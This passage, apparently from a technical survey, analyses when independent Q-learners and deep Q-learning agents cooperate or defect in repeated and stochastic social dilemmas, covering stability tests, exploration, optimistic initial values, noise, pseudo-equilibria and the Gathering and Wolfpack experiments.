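Exploration by the other agents can drive a Q-learner away from the equilibrium. When a partner explores, the agent may receive a reward and reach a state that equilibrium play would not have produced, which can make its estimate badly wrong. One bad estimate does little damage if the agent averages it with many good ones. The proof therefore has to make two kinds of accident unlikely: exploration during the first L visits to a state, and two explorations within L visits to the same state, for some large number L. It does so by reducing learning and exploration over time. The nth update of a Q-table entry has learning rate α₀/n, and each agent explores at step t with probability α₀/t. A small enough α₀ keeps the total probability of an accident below η.

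The theorem is about repeated games, but its proof for Q-learning seems to need only finitely many states and a next state determined by the current state and joint action. The two-state donation game has both properties, so we can use it to see how close to the correct values the agents must start. At δ = 0.9, if both players always help, the correct values of helping and defecting are 20 and 19.2 in state A, and 18 and 17.2 in state B. The margin ξ is 0.8, so all eight entries in the two agents' tables would have to start within 0.2 of these values, whereas every entry in a table of all zeros is off by at least 17.2.

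The proof also requires extremely low learning rates. No step gives a reward above 3, so 30 is a safe upper bound on the Q-values. With that bound and η set to 10%, L is 750 and α₀ has to be below about 0.00003. The chance that either agent explores even once in the first billion steps is then about 0.14%. A sharper proof might allow faster learning, but under these conditions the agents keep their policies largely because they hardly learn anything.

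The theorem gives no lower bound on the size of the basins and doesn't cover agents that start outside them, so it does not establish the conclusion by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues that standard learning algorithms are "prone to discover" such equilibria. They list the size of the basins as a question for future work.

A similar result holds in games with a changing physical state for agents that adjust their action probabilities directly instead of learning Q-values. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, proved that policy-gradient learners starting near a strict equilibrium of a stochastic game converge to it with high probability. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend this to a wider family of such methods, but do not state an extension to stochastic games for Q-learning. Their argument about rare accidents would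 need to change if transitions are random, because an agent's estimates would then vary from visit to visit even when nobody explores.

### Equilibria that require randomising

The theorem excludes punishments that require randomising. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a Q-learner cannot play two tied actions with particular probabilities, and any error in its estimates breaks the tie.

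Limiting punishers to pure strategies makes no difference in the donation game, where they only have to defect. It matters in matching pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A player can hold the other to an average of 0 by randomising evenly, but one who always shows the same side can be beaten every time, so both players' pure minmax payoffs are 1. No feasible payoff vector gives both players more than that, so the theorem covers no outcome.

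In some stochastic games, even perfectly accurate Q-values do not contain enough information to recover the equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, give an example with two states, in which player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The active player can keep the game where it is or send it to the other state:

| State | Active player's action | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
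|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0, 0 |

At δ = 3/4, no pair of deterministic Markov policies is an equilibrium. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so player 2 prefers to keep too. But if player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send again. In the only equilibrium in Markov policies, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

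Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with different rewards and the same equilibrium Q-values, but a different equilibrium policy. So even an agent that knew all the Q-values couldn't tell from them how often to send. Both players could do better with memory. If player 1 sends the game to state 2 and player 2 keeps it there, their discounted payoffs from state 1 are 9 and 6, compared with 4 and about 5.3 in the Markov equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium if player 1 threatens to keep the game in state 1 forever if player 2 ever sends it back, but player 1 has to remember whether that has happened.

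Learning methods that store probabilities also have trouble with such equilibria. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor–critic agents, which learn action probabilities alongside value estimates. It proves that without exploration, an equilibrium in which every agent gives every action a positive probability in every state cannot attract all nearby policies. It also shows, in a two-state version of matching pennies, that such an equilibrium can attract all nearby policies when agents explore enough.

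### A stability test for stochastic games

Policies that do not randomise are easier to check. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues give a test that covers stochastic games, including those with random transitions, and allows for constant exploration:

1. Choose a non-randomising policy for each agent.
2. Assume that every agent follows its policy except when it explores, and solve a set of linear equations for the resulting Q-values.
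3. Check whether the prescribed action has the strictly highest Q-value for every agent in every state.

If the policies pass the test, the Q-values are *asymptotically stable*, meaning that the average effect of the updates returns them to their previous values after a small disturbance. Much as in the proof of Theorem 4.1, small errors leave everyone's greedy actions unchanged, so each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which Q-learning corrects errors. If some prescribed action has a strictly lower value than an alternative, no equilibrium of the learning process has these greedy policies. The test describes only the average update at a low learning rate, so it does not give the probability that agents stay near the equilibrium.

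Geng and colleagues apply it to the repeated donation game with agents that recall one step. Three policies with this much memory are well known:

- **Grim trigger** helps only if both players helped at the last step.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift** helps if both players did the same thing at the last step, whether they helped or defected.
- **Tit-for-tat** copies the partner's last action.

The table gives the conditions for these policies and for the two cooperative policies of the two-state game. The last column uses a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 for the repeated game, and the usual payoffs for the two-state game.

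| Both agents' policy | Stable when exploration is rare | Stable at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game: grim trigger | δ > c/b | 0.39 < δ < 0.97 |
| Repeated game: win-stay, lose-shift | δ > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.65 |
| Repeated game: tit-for-tat | Never | Never |
| Repeated game: always help | Never | Never |
| Two-state game: help in A, defect in B | δ > c/b_A | 0.38 < δ < 0.96 |
| Two-state game: always help | δ > c/(b_A − b_B) | δ > 0.55 |

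Permanent defection meets the conditions in both games at every δ. For the two-state game, the conditions under rare exploration reduce to the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 that we found for strict equilibria.

The condition for always helping in the two-state game is easy to derive. Helping costs c. It also brings the game to A at the next step if the partner helps too, which has probability 1 − ε/2. Being in A instead of B is worth an extra b_A − b_B if the partner helps there, again with probability 1 − ε/2, and makes no difference after that because both agents help in either state. Helping is therefore better when

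δ (1 − ε/2)² (b_A − b_B) > c

In the repeated game, b_A and b_B are equal, so the left side is zero and always helping fails.

Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. Against a tit-for-tat partner, whatever happened at the last step, helping lowers an agent's payoff by c now and makes the partner help at the next step, which is worth about δb. The best reply is therefore to help at every step if δb is larger than c, and to defect at every step if it is smaller. Tit-for-tat requires helping after some histories and defecting after others, so it is never the strict best reply to itself.

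Two tit-for-tat players who begin by helping are nevertheless in a Nash equilibrium if they are patient enough, because neither ever has to retaliate. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium* (2021) explains that a learner, by contrast, compares action values after every history in its table, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) had already found that the only deterministic policies with one step of memory that remain equilibria under this comparison are permanent defection, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift.

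The upper limits on δ in the table are more surprising, since patience usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose two agents help in A and defect in B, and the game is in B. Helping there lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and normally achieves nothing, but with ε = 0.1 there is a 5% chance that the partner helps by accident, which returns the game to A and restarts cooperation. At δ = 0.99 a return to A is worth about 30, so a 5% chance of it is worth about 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost by helping. The agent therefore prefers to help in B, and "help in A, defect in B" is no longer an equilibrium. Grim trigger has an upper limit for the same reason.

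A policy that passes is a best reply only among policies with the same memory. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues illustrate this with win-stay, lose-shift players who see noisy private signals of each other's actions. When the error rate is small, win-stay, lose-shift is a strict equilibrium among policies with one step of recall, so it has a basin of attraction. But a player who remembered more could sometimes tell that an apparent defection was a false signal, and would do better to ignore it.

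### How exploration changes the outcome

All the cooperative equilibria in the table have an ideal payoff of 2 per step when play starts with mutual help, but their payoffs differ greatly when agents keep exploring.

At ε = 0.1, two agents whose policy is to help only in A spend about 2.5% of their time there, in spells of about 10 steps separated by spells of about 400 steps in B. Two agents whose policy is to always help both help on about 90% of steps.

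The repeated game gives a similar contrast:

| Both agents' policy | Steps on which both help | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state game: help in A, defect in B | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Two-state game: always help | 90% | 1.71 |
| Repeated game: grim trigger | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Repeated game: win-stay, lose-shift | 82% | 1.73 |

Whether the agents stay near a cooperative equilibrium depends on how they recover from an accidental defection. After one player defects by mistake, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once, then cooperate again because they both chose the same action. Two grim trigger players keep defecting until both cooperate by mistake at the same step.

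Less exploration does not make the unforgiving policies more cooperative. For agents that help only in A, the share of time in A is exactly ε/4, so it falls as ε falls. At ε = 0.01, a spell of cooperation lasts about 100 steps, and the defection that follows lasts about 40,000. An experiment that starts in A and stops after 50 steps would probably record only cooperation.

Exploration that fades over time can make the outcome even worse. With the schedule in the proof of Theorem 4.1, each agent explores at step t with probability α₀/t. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so sooner or later one of two grim trigger players defects by accident. Both explore at the same step with probability (α₀/t)², which has a finite sum, so joint accidents eventually stop. If the agents' greedy policies never change, they end up defecting forever with probability 1, even though help still has the highest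 Q-value after mutual help. This doesn't contradict the theorem's payoff guarantee, which concerns the discounted sum from the first step. Steps far in the future have almost no weight in that sum, so it can be close to the target even if cooperation later ends for good.

### Leaving the equilibrium

With a constant learning rate, the Q-values can also drift far enough to change the agents' policies. Suppose two agents in the two-state game have a policy of always helping, with δ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and exactly correct Q-values. In A, helping is worth 17.65 and defecting 17.02. If a partner defects by accident while the agent helps, the agent gets −1 instead of 2 and moves to B. With α = 0.1, this update lowers the value of helping by 0.45, to 17.20. If the partner accidentally defects again within the agent's next five attempts to help in A, defecting has the higher value and the agent's policy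 changes. The chance of a second accident that soon is roughly 23%. With α = 0.01, the policy would change only after about fifteen accidents in a row.

Agents with ordinary learning rates may not stay at a cooperative equilibrium even if it passes the stability test. In most of their simulations, Geng and colleagues reduce the noise in each update by averaging over a batch of 64 interactions.

Agents that never stop exploring may never settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one step of memory and constant learning and exploration rates. They prove that if the learning rate is low enough, the process keeps returning to every pair of greedy policies, out of 256 possible pairs, in which each policy is a best reply to some policy. These include the pair that always defects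 and any cooperative equilibria, so no equilibrium is permanent. They therefore measure cooperation by the share of time that agents spend with cooperative policies.

Meylahn and Schäfer predict this share by comparing the gaps between the Q-values of the two actions at each equilibrium. They reason that random updates are less likely to reverse a larger gap. In the repeated donation game with c = 1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the gap under permanent defection is 1. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is 0.38 if the benefit is 3 and 1.84 if the benefit is 5. By this reasoning, defection should be more durable when the benefit is 3, and cooperation when it is 5. The boundary they derive from such comparisons predicted which kind of policy dominated their simulations, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

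Agents could also stay longer at good equilibria if they explored less when they were doing well. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses such a rule for discounted stochastic games. Each agent holds a belief about the others' policies, plays a near-best reply for a long period and then tests the belief against what it observed. If the belief passes, the agent still occasionally replaces it, with a probability that falls as its expected payoff rises. The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to disturb the current outcome. As exploration and testing errors become rare, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off agent's payoff. In the donation game, this would favour cooperation over permanent defection. But these agents calculate their replies from the payoff and transition tables,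 which independent Q-learners do not have.

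## When do independent Q-learners reach cooperation from an ordinary start?

Independent Q-learners that start with blank or random values often learn to defect, even in games where cooperation would be stable once reached. Overly high starting values, moderate exploration or noisy updates can lead them out of defection, but each works only under particular conditions. Some cooperation in simulations lasts only because the agents rarely check whether defecting would earn a higher reward.

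### How large is the defecting basin?

In the two-state donation game, the policy of always helping is stable when δ(1 − ε/2)²(b_A − b_B) > c, where 1 − ε/2 is the probability that the partner helps. The same reasoning covers a partner that helps with any probability p in both states. Helping is then the better action only when

p > √( c / (δ(b_A − b_B)) )

With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.745. The table shows how much an agent gains or loses in the long run by helping at one step instead of defecting.

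| Partner's behaviour | Probability of helping | Advantage of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Defects except when exploring at ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.9955 |
| Acts at random | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| At the threshold | 0.745 | 0 |
| Helps except when exploring at ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | +0.62 |

So two agents that start out acting roughly at random learn to defect, much as the two hunters learn to hunt hare, and p falls further below the threshold.

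More patience hardly changes this. The threshold is 0.711 at δ = 0.99 and approaches 0.707 as δ approaches 1. The reward for helping arrives only one step later, so an agent with δ = 0.9 already gives it 90% of its full weight. Patience also matters little against a partner that never helps in B, even though losing A is then permanent. In that case, the threshold for the partner's behaviour in A is √(c/(δb_A)), which is 0.61 at δ = 0.9 and 0.58 in the limit. A bigger difference between the two states would lower the threshold much more. With b_A = 9 instead of 3, helping in both states would be worthwhile against any partner that helps more than 37% of the time.

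Once both agents defect, they have almost no evidence that cooperation could work. At ε = 0.1, both help by accident at the same step only about once in 400 steps. Geng and colleagues derive the resulting advantage of helping in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*:

−c + δε²(b_A − b_B)/4

For the payoffs here, this is the −0.9955 in the table, almost the full cost of helping.

A lucky streak would have to be very long to make an agent switch from defecting to helping. Suppose both agents have accurate values for mutual defection, α = 0.1, and the partner happens to help every time the agent tries helping in B. If the agent's other estimates stay the same, this must happen 31 times in a row before its estimated value for helping exceeds its estimate for defecting, and each coincidence has a 5% chance. Mutual help in B gives no immediate reward, and the agent hasn't yet learned that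 A could be worth much.

### Optimistic starting values

Agents can leave defection without a lucky streak if their initial estimates are too high. An agent that keeps defecting learns that mutual defection brings a low reward, but its estimate for helping stays high because it never helps. Eventually its estimate for defecting falls below its estimate for helping, so it switches to helping.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that this can lead Q-learners from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Their two players remember one step and share a single Q-table. Initially the table favours defection after every possible record, and both players have just defected. Write Q(DD, C) for the initial value of cooperating after mutual defection and Q(CC, C) for that of cooperating after mutual cooperation.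 The main condition is

P/(1 − δ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − δ)

The three fixed quantities are the values of permanent defection, of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and of permanent cooperation. In the repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, they are 0, 9.47 and 20. Q(CC, C) must also exceed the initial value of defecting after mutual defection, and the players must be patient enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium.

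Without exploration, learning then goes through three phases:

1. Both players keep defecting, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0. At some point it drops below Q(DD, C).
2. The players now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 9.47 and drops below Q(CC, C).
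3. The players cooperate at every step, and Q(CC, C) rises towards 20.

The number of steps in each of the first two phases is proportional to 1/α. The players never learn to punish a defection. Their final policy defects after a mismatch only because the initial Q-values favored defection there, and no mismatch ever occurs to change those values.

The theorem for players who explore is weaker. If ε and α are small enough, then with high probability the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or another policy, lose-shift. Lose-shift cooperates only after mutual defection, so two players who use it cooperate on every second step, and it is not an equilibrium. The proof bounds the number of exploratory actions during each phase. Each update changes a Q-value by at most an amount proportional to α, so a few exploratory actions cannot reverse the order of the Q-values.

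Too much exploration prevents cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 steps for each of several combinations of learning and exploration rates, with δ = 0.6. Cooperation was most common when both rates were low. No run ended in cooperation when players took the lower-valued action 20% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 when exploration picks uniformly from both actions. Win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium at that rate.

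A programmer can easily choose the starting values in a table, but not in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest first training the agent against a random partner. They trained a small deep Q-network this way for 500 iterations, then let it play against itself while its exploration rate fell from 100% to 1%. The network moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

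Training against a random partner cannot satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, because it gives cooperation the same value after every record, and the theorem requires a higher value after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. In the repeated donation game at δ = 0.9, this training gives defecting a value of 15 and cooperating a value of 14 after every record. Two players who both start with these values, use α = 0.1 and stop exploring still go through the same three phases and end up cooperating.

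The same thing can happen in the two-state donation game. An agent that has learned against a random partner has these values at δ = 0.9:

| State | Helping | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.45 | 6 |
| B | 4.45 | 5 |

Suppose two agents share this table, start in B, use α = 0.1 and stop exploring. They defect for 12 steps, until the value of defecting in B falls below 4.45. For the next eight steps they help in B and defect in A, and after that they help in both states. They reach this best equilibrium in 20 steps even though defection started with the higher value in both states. A table of zeros would not have led them there, because permanent defection also earns 0, so zero is not an optimistic estimate.

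All this depends heavily on the shared table, which makes both players change policy at the same step. Independent learners have separate tables. If one agent in the example started helping in B slightly before its partner, it would get −1 and stay in B. That single update would lower its value of helping from 4.45 to about 4.31, and it would go back to defecting. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their analysis. Earlier simulations with separate tables also produced cooperation most of the time, but the agents kept switching between policies.

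### When exploration removes the defecting equilibrium

Exploration can also raise p directly by making agents cooperate more often than their Q-values justify. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng and colleagues find a game in which this effect eliminates the defecting equilibrium.

Their agents are actor–critic learners, and the learning rule rewards each agent for keeping its choices varied, with a weight τ. In equilibrium, an agent's probability x of cooperating satisfies

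ln( x/(1 − x) ) = ( Q(C) − Q(D) )/τ

An agent therefore takes a slightly worse action almost as often as the best one, but rarely takes a much worse one. An ε-greedy agent takes a worse action at the same rate no matter how much worse it is.

The game also has two states. The good state is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection moves the players to a bad state in which they earn nothing whatever they do, and from which they return with probability 0.05 per step. With δ = 0.9, Geng and colleagues found these outcomes:

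| Exploration weight τ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About half of all starting policies lead to cooperation |
| 1.5 | Every starting policy that gives both actions some probability leads to cooperation |
| 3 and 5.5 | Exploration begins to undermine cooperation |

This follows from the equilibrium condition. If both agents cooperate with the same probability in the good state, cooperation has the higher value once that probability exceeds about 48%. When the partner always defects, the value of defection is 1 higher than that of cooperation. At τ = 0.5, an agent with such a partner cooperates about 12% of the time, far below the threshold. At τ = 1.5, it cooperates 34% of the time. If both agents do so, the advantage of defection shrinks to 0.56, which raises cooperation to 41%, and this continues until they pass 48%. At τ = 5.5, the agents choose almost at random and cooperate only slightly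 more than half the time.

The same method would fail in the two-state donation game with its usual payoffs. Exploration of this kind pulls agents towards choosing each action half the time. That is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in Geng and colleagues' game, but in the donation game helping is worthwhile only if the partner helps at least 74.5% of the time. Two identical agents that start by helping half the time or less in both states would therefore never learn to help more than half the time, whatever τ is. Helping would be worthwhile under random play only if δ(b_A − b_B) exceeded 4c, and here it is 1.8c.

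This comparison with a random partner resembles the test for risk dominance, and moderate exploration helps when cooperation passes it.

### Escape by noise

So far, we have mostly followed the average effect of the updates. Real Q-learners update from individual experiences or small samples, and the resulting errors can push them from one basin into another.

Sandholm and Crites (1996) published an early study of such learners in a social dilemma, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Most earlier research on reinforcement learning had involved a single agent or agents with fully aligned interests. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, list the study among papers that describe cooperation between independent learners as unlikely. Barfuss and Meylahn's own results suggest that Sandholm and Crites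 used too few iterations and too little exploration to see much cooperation between two learners.

Barfuss and Meylahn study the repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents that remember only the previous round. Each agent keeps its own table of action values and learns with Expected SARSA, which is much like Q-learning but estimates the value of the next state by averaging over the actions the agent might take there, including exploratory ones, instead of assuming the best action.

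The agents first received exact averages for every update, which removed the noise. When each agent switched immediately to its best reply, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of policies led to win-stay, lose-shift. Slower learning led to it much more often. With δ = 0.99 and learning and exploration rates below about 0.1, up to 40–50% of 250 random starting Q-tables led to win-stay, lose-shift. At higher rates, more than half led to permanent defection.

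Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the noise. Their agents kept their policies fixed for a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 steps, then updated them from that batch. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%. The shares in permanent defection and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, so runs were leaving those equilibria for the cooperative one. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest, but don't prove, that win-stay, lose-shift is harder for noise to disrupt.

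The agents needed on the order of 100,000 steps to reach cooperation when they updated in batches, and a million when they updated after every step. Exploration had to be moderate, because ε = 0.3 produced little cooperation and ε = 0.03 made learning slow. An experiment that stops after a few thousand steps might therefore record defection in a game where the same agents would later cooperate.

#### Batch size and risk dominance

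How often noise moves agents out of an equilibrium depends on the size of the noise and on how much more the agents value the equilibrium action than the alternatives. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues show that the random part of an update is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of experiences in a batch, so making the batch four times as large halves the noise.

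They calculate the effect for a one-state Stag Hunt in which a learner plays against a copy of itself. When exploration is rare but each batch still contains plenty of exploratory actions, the rates of leaving the two equilibria are roughly

leaving mutual defection: exp[ −(B/α) (P − S)²/(R − S)² ]

leaving mutual cooperation: exp[ −(B/α) (R − T)²/(T − P)² ]

These rates are already small, and doubling the batch size squares them, which makes them even smaller. In simulations that started from mutual defection with ε fixed at 0.1, agents switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches and kept defecting with large ones.

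If cooperation is risk-dominant, which here means R + S > T + P, the agents leave defection more often than they leave cooperation, so they spend more time cooperating. The formulas can also give this result when cooperation is not risk-dominant. The table compares the payoffs that Geng and colleagues used with those of the two hunters from earlier, where hunting stag is cooperation and hunting hare is defection. The last two columns give the number that multiplies B/α in the exponent, so a smaller number means agents leave more easily.

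| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Risk-dominant action | Leaving defection | Leaving cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues: 4, 0, 2, 1 | Cooperate | 0.0625 | 4 |
| The two hunters: 4, 0, 3, 2 | Defect | 0.25 | 1 |

By these formulas, the hunters would also spend most of their time hunting stag, even though hare is risk-dominant, because the noise comes mainly from the action that agents rarely try. When both usually hunt hare, a hunter's few attempts at stag pay either 4 or 0, so its estimate for stag fluctuates a lot. Its estimate for hare is much steadier when both usually hunt stag, since the rare attempts at hare pay 3 or 2. Meylahn and Schäfer's method for predicting how durable an equilibrium is compares only the gaps between values, while this calculation also accounts for noise in the estimates.

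Playing against a copy makes it easier to switch to stag, because one lucky batch switches both hunters at once. If the hunters had separate tables, the first to switch would get 0 on almost every hunt until the other switched too. The formulas therefore don't show what two independent hunters would do, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Garrido-Merchán's claim that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

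#### Noise or optimism?

Geng and colleagues also simulated agents with separate tables in a two-state donation game, using batches of 64. All the tables initially favoured defection, but in 100 runs the agents consistently learned to help in both states. Geng and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise.

Their game was easier than the worked example. With b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, helping is the better choice once the partner helps about 58% of the time, and mutual help in B gives each agent 1 immediately instead of nothing.

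Optimism may also have contributed, because exploration in these runs fell from ε = 1 to ε = 0.01. An agent that had fully learned the values of random play would value defection in B at about 1,000, but defection there is worth only about 10 once both agents defect and explore at ε = 0.01. With such a high δ, an inflated estimate takes thousands of updates to correct, and meanwhile the agents have a reason to try helping again. A run with fixed exploration and accurate starting values would separate the two explanations. Geng and colleagues varied the batch size directly only in the Stag Hunt.

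Another of their simulations indirectly supports the noise explanation. It had 105 agents in overlapping groups of three, each playing a two-state public goods game, in which the players share the returns on everyone's contributions. Agents in fewer groups collected fewer experiences between updates, so their updates were noisier, and they reached cooperation sooner.

### Cooperation that is not an equilibrium

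Agents can also cooperate for a long time when defecting would clearly earn them more. Consider the one-state donation game with agents that have no memory. Defecting always earns c more than helping, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium at any exploration rate. Yet Geng and colleagues find that two Q-learners with identical starting values can settle into a pattern of mostly helping when

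ε < 1 − √(c/b)

For b = 3 and c = 1, this means an exploration rate below 0.42.

Geng and colleagues call this pattern a pseudo-equilibrium. It arises because agents update the value of the action they prefer much more often than the value of the other one. Suppose both agents are helping. Through occasional exploration, they gradually learn that defecting pays more, and once defecting has the higher value, both switch to it. Each now earns almost nothing, so the value of defecting falls quickly, while the value of helping hardly changes because the agents rarely try it. Helping soon has the higher value again, and both switch back. The two values stay almost equal as the agents keep switching.

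Geng and colleagues also calculate how much of the time helping is the preferred action:

1/2 + (1/(2(1 − ε))) √( (b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c) )

With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 97%, so each agent helps on about 92% of steps once we include exploration. That is close to the 95% for two agents in the two-state game that explore at the same rate and otherwise always help. The cooperation rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether agents have found an equilibrium, and this also matters for experiments with pricing algorithms.

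The basin of the pseudo-equilibrium can be large. When exploration is very rare, it includes every identical pair of starting tables in which helping has the higher value, and every identical pair in which defecting has the higher value but helping is still valued above what permanent defection earns. The optimistic starting values that lead Bertrand and colleagues' players to win-stay, lose-shift can therefore also lead agents without memory to cooperate, even though their cooperation is not an equilibrium.

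More exploration destroys the pseudo-equilibrium, because the agents then update both actions at similar rates. But too much exploration also destroys win-stay, lose-shift, so raising exploration doesn't reliably identify a real equilibrium. A better test is to freeze the partner's policy, with its usual exploration, while the agent keeps learning. In the two-state game with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent whose partner always helps except when exploring gains 0.62 by helping, so it keeps helping. In the one-state game, an agent whose partner is frozen at helping 92% of the time still earns 1 more by defecting, and it soon learns to defect.

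## What have deep Q-learning agents done in social dilemmas?

Deep Q-learning agents that learn independently have fought over scarce apples and harvested shared orchards until nothing grew back. These results are weak evidence that independent learners cannot find cooperation, because in most of the experiments the agents had no memory of what others had done, and in some of the games no cooperative equilibrium exists for agents without memory.

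### Cooperation as a skill

In the donation game, helping is a single action. On a map, an agent has to learn how to move, where to find rewards and how to treat the others, so "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the *sequential social dilemma* to cover such cases. It is a stochastic game with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones. Write V(π, π′) for the long-run discounted reward of a player who uses π while the other uses π′. A cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D then give the four familiar payoffs:

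R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, these payoffs form an ordinary social dilemma with R > S and 2R > T + S.

In games played on a map, agents can be more or less cooperative, so researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues do this by setting thresholds on a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival.

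### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a small map. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither player gains or loses reward directly from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

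In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both wolves are within it. A wolf can therefore hunt alone or make sure its partner is close before the capture.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Its input was a picture of the area up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, and its output was a value for each of eight actions. The exploration rate ε fell steadily from 1 to 0.1, and the discount factor δ was 0.99 by default. An episode lasted 1,000 steps. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

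The agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and any later change in the firing rate was nearly always an increase. In Wolfpack, the agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the radius was wider. Some did this by meeting first and then going after the prey together, while others found the prey and waited beside it.

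Leibo and colleagues built what they call an empirical payoff matrix to find out which dilemma the agents faced. For Gathering, they used agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as the defectors. They drew policies from both groups, played every pairing for an episode, and repeated this until the average payoffs settled. They did the same for each combination of apple delay and removal time.

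Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed encourages aggression because a player who removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear does too, because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players take turns removing each other and each get some. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and Snowdrift games, depending on the bonus and the radius.

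Leibo and colleagues then varied the size of the agents' networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. DeepMind's summary of the work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that in Gathering the agents with larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity. The likely reason is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack the harder skill is coordinating with a partner. Agents may therefore cooperate only because cooperation was easier to learn, and a payoff matrix would not show that.

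Agents that stored a million steps of past experience defected less in both games than agents that stored 100,000. A larger store contains more experience of the other agent. In Gathering, this improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, and in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

### Why patient agents fought more

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor δ defected more. A reader of the folk theorem would expect the opposite, because patient players have more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

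In Gathering, removing a rival is an investment. The attacker gives up apples now, while it chases and aims, and gets more apples later. Suppose two players who share the map each collect an apple every ten steps, and a player alone collects one every five. An attack takes ten steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and then removes the rival for 25 steps:

| δ | Value of the apples given up | Value of the extra apples later |
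|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.01 |

With these numbers, attacking is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.945. Leibo and colleagues offer this kind of delayed reward as the likely explanation. It also fits their observation that even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples were very plentiful. If apples return faster than one player can pick them, a player gains nothing from being alone.

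In the donation game, by contrast, defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss, so a higher δ can only make defection less attractive to a player whose partner helps. The folk theorem doesn't depend on this order of events. If an attack brings a delayed gain, a long enough punishment can still outweigh it for patient players. But the punishment has to depend on the attack. An agent in Gathering chooses its action from its current view, so a player who returns after being removed has no record of having been shot. A patient attacker can therefore gain from attacking without being punished for it.

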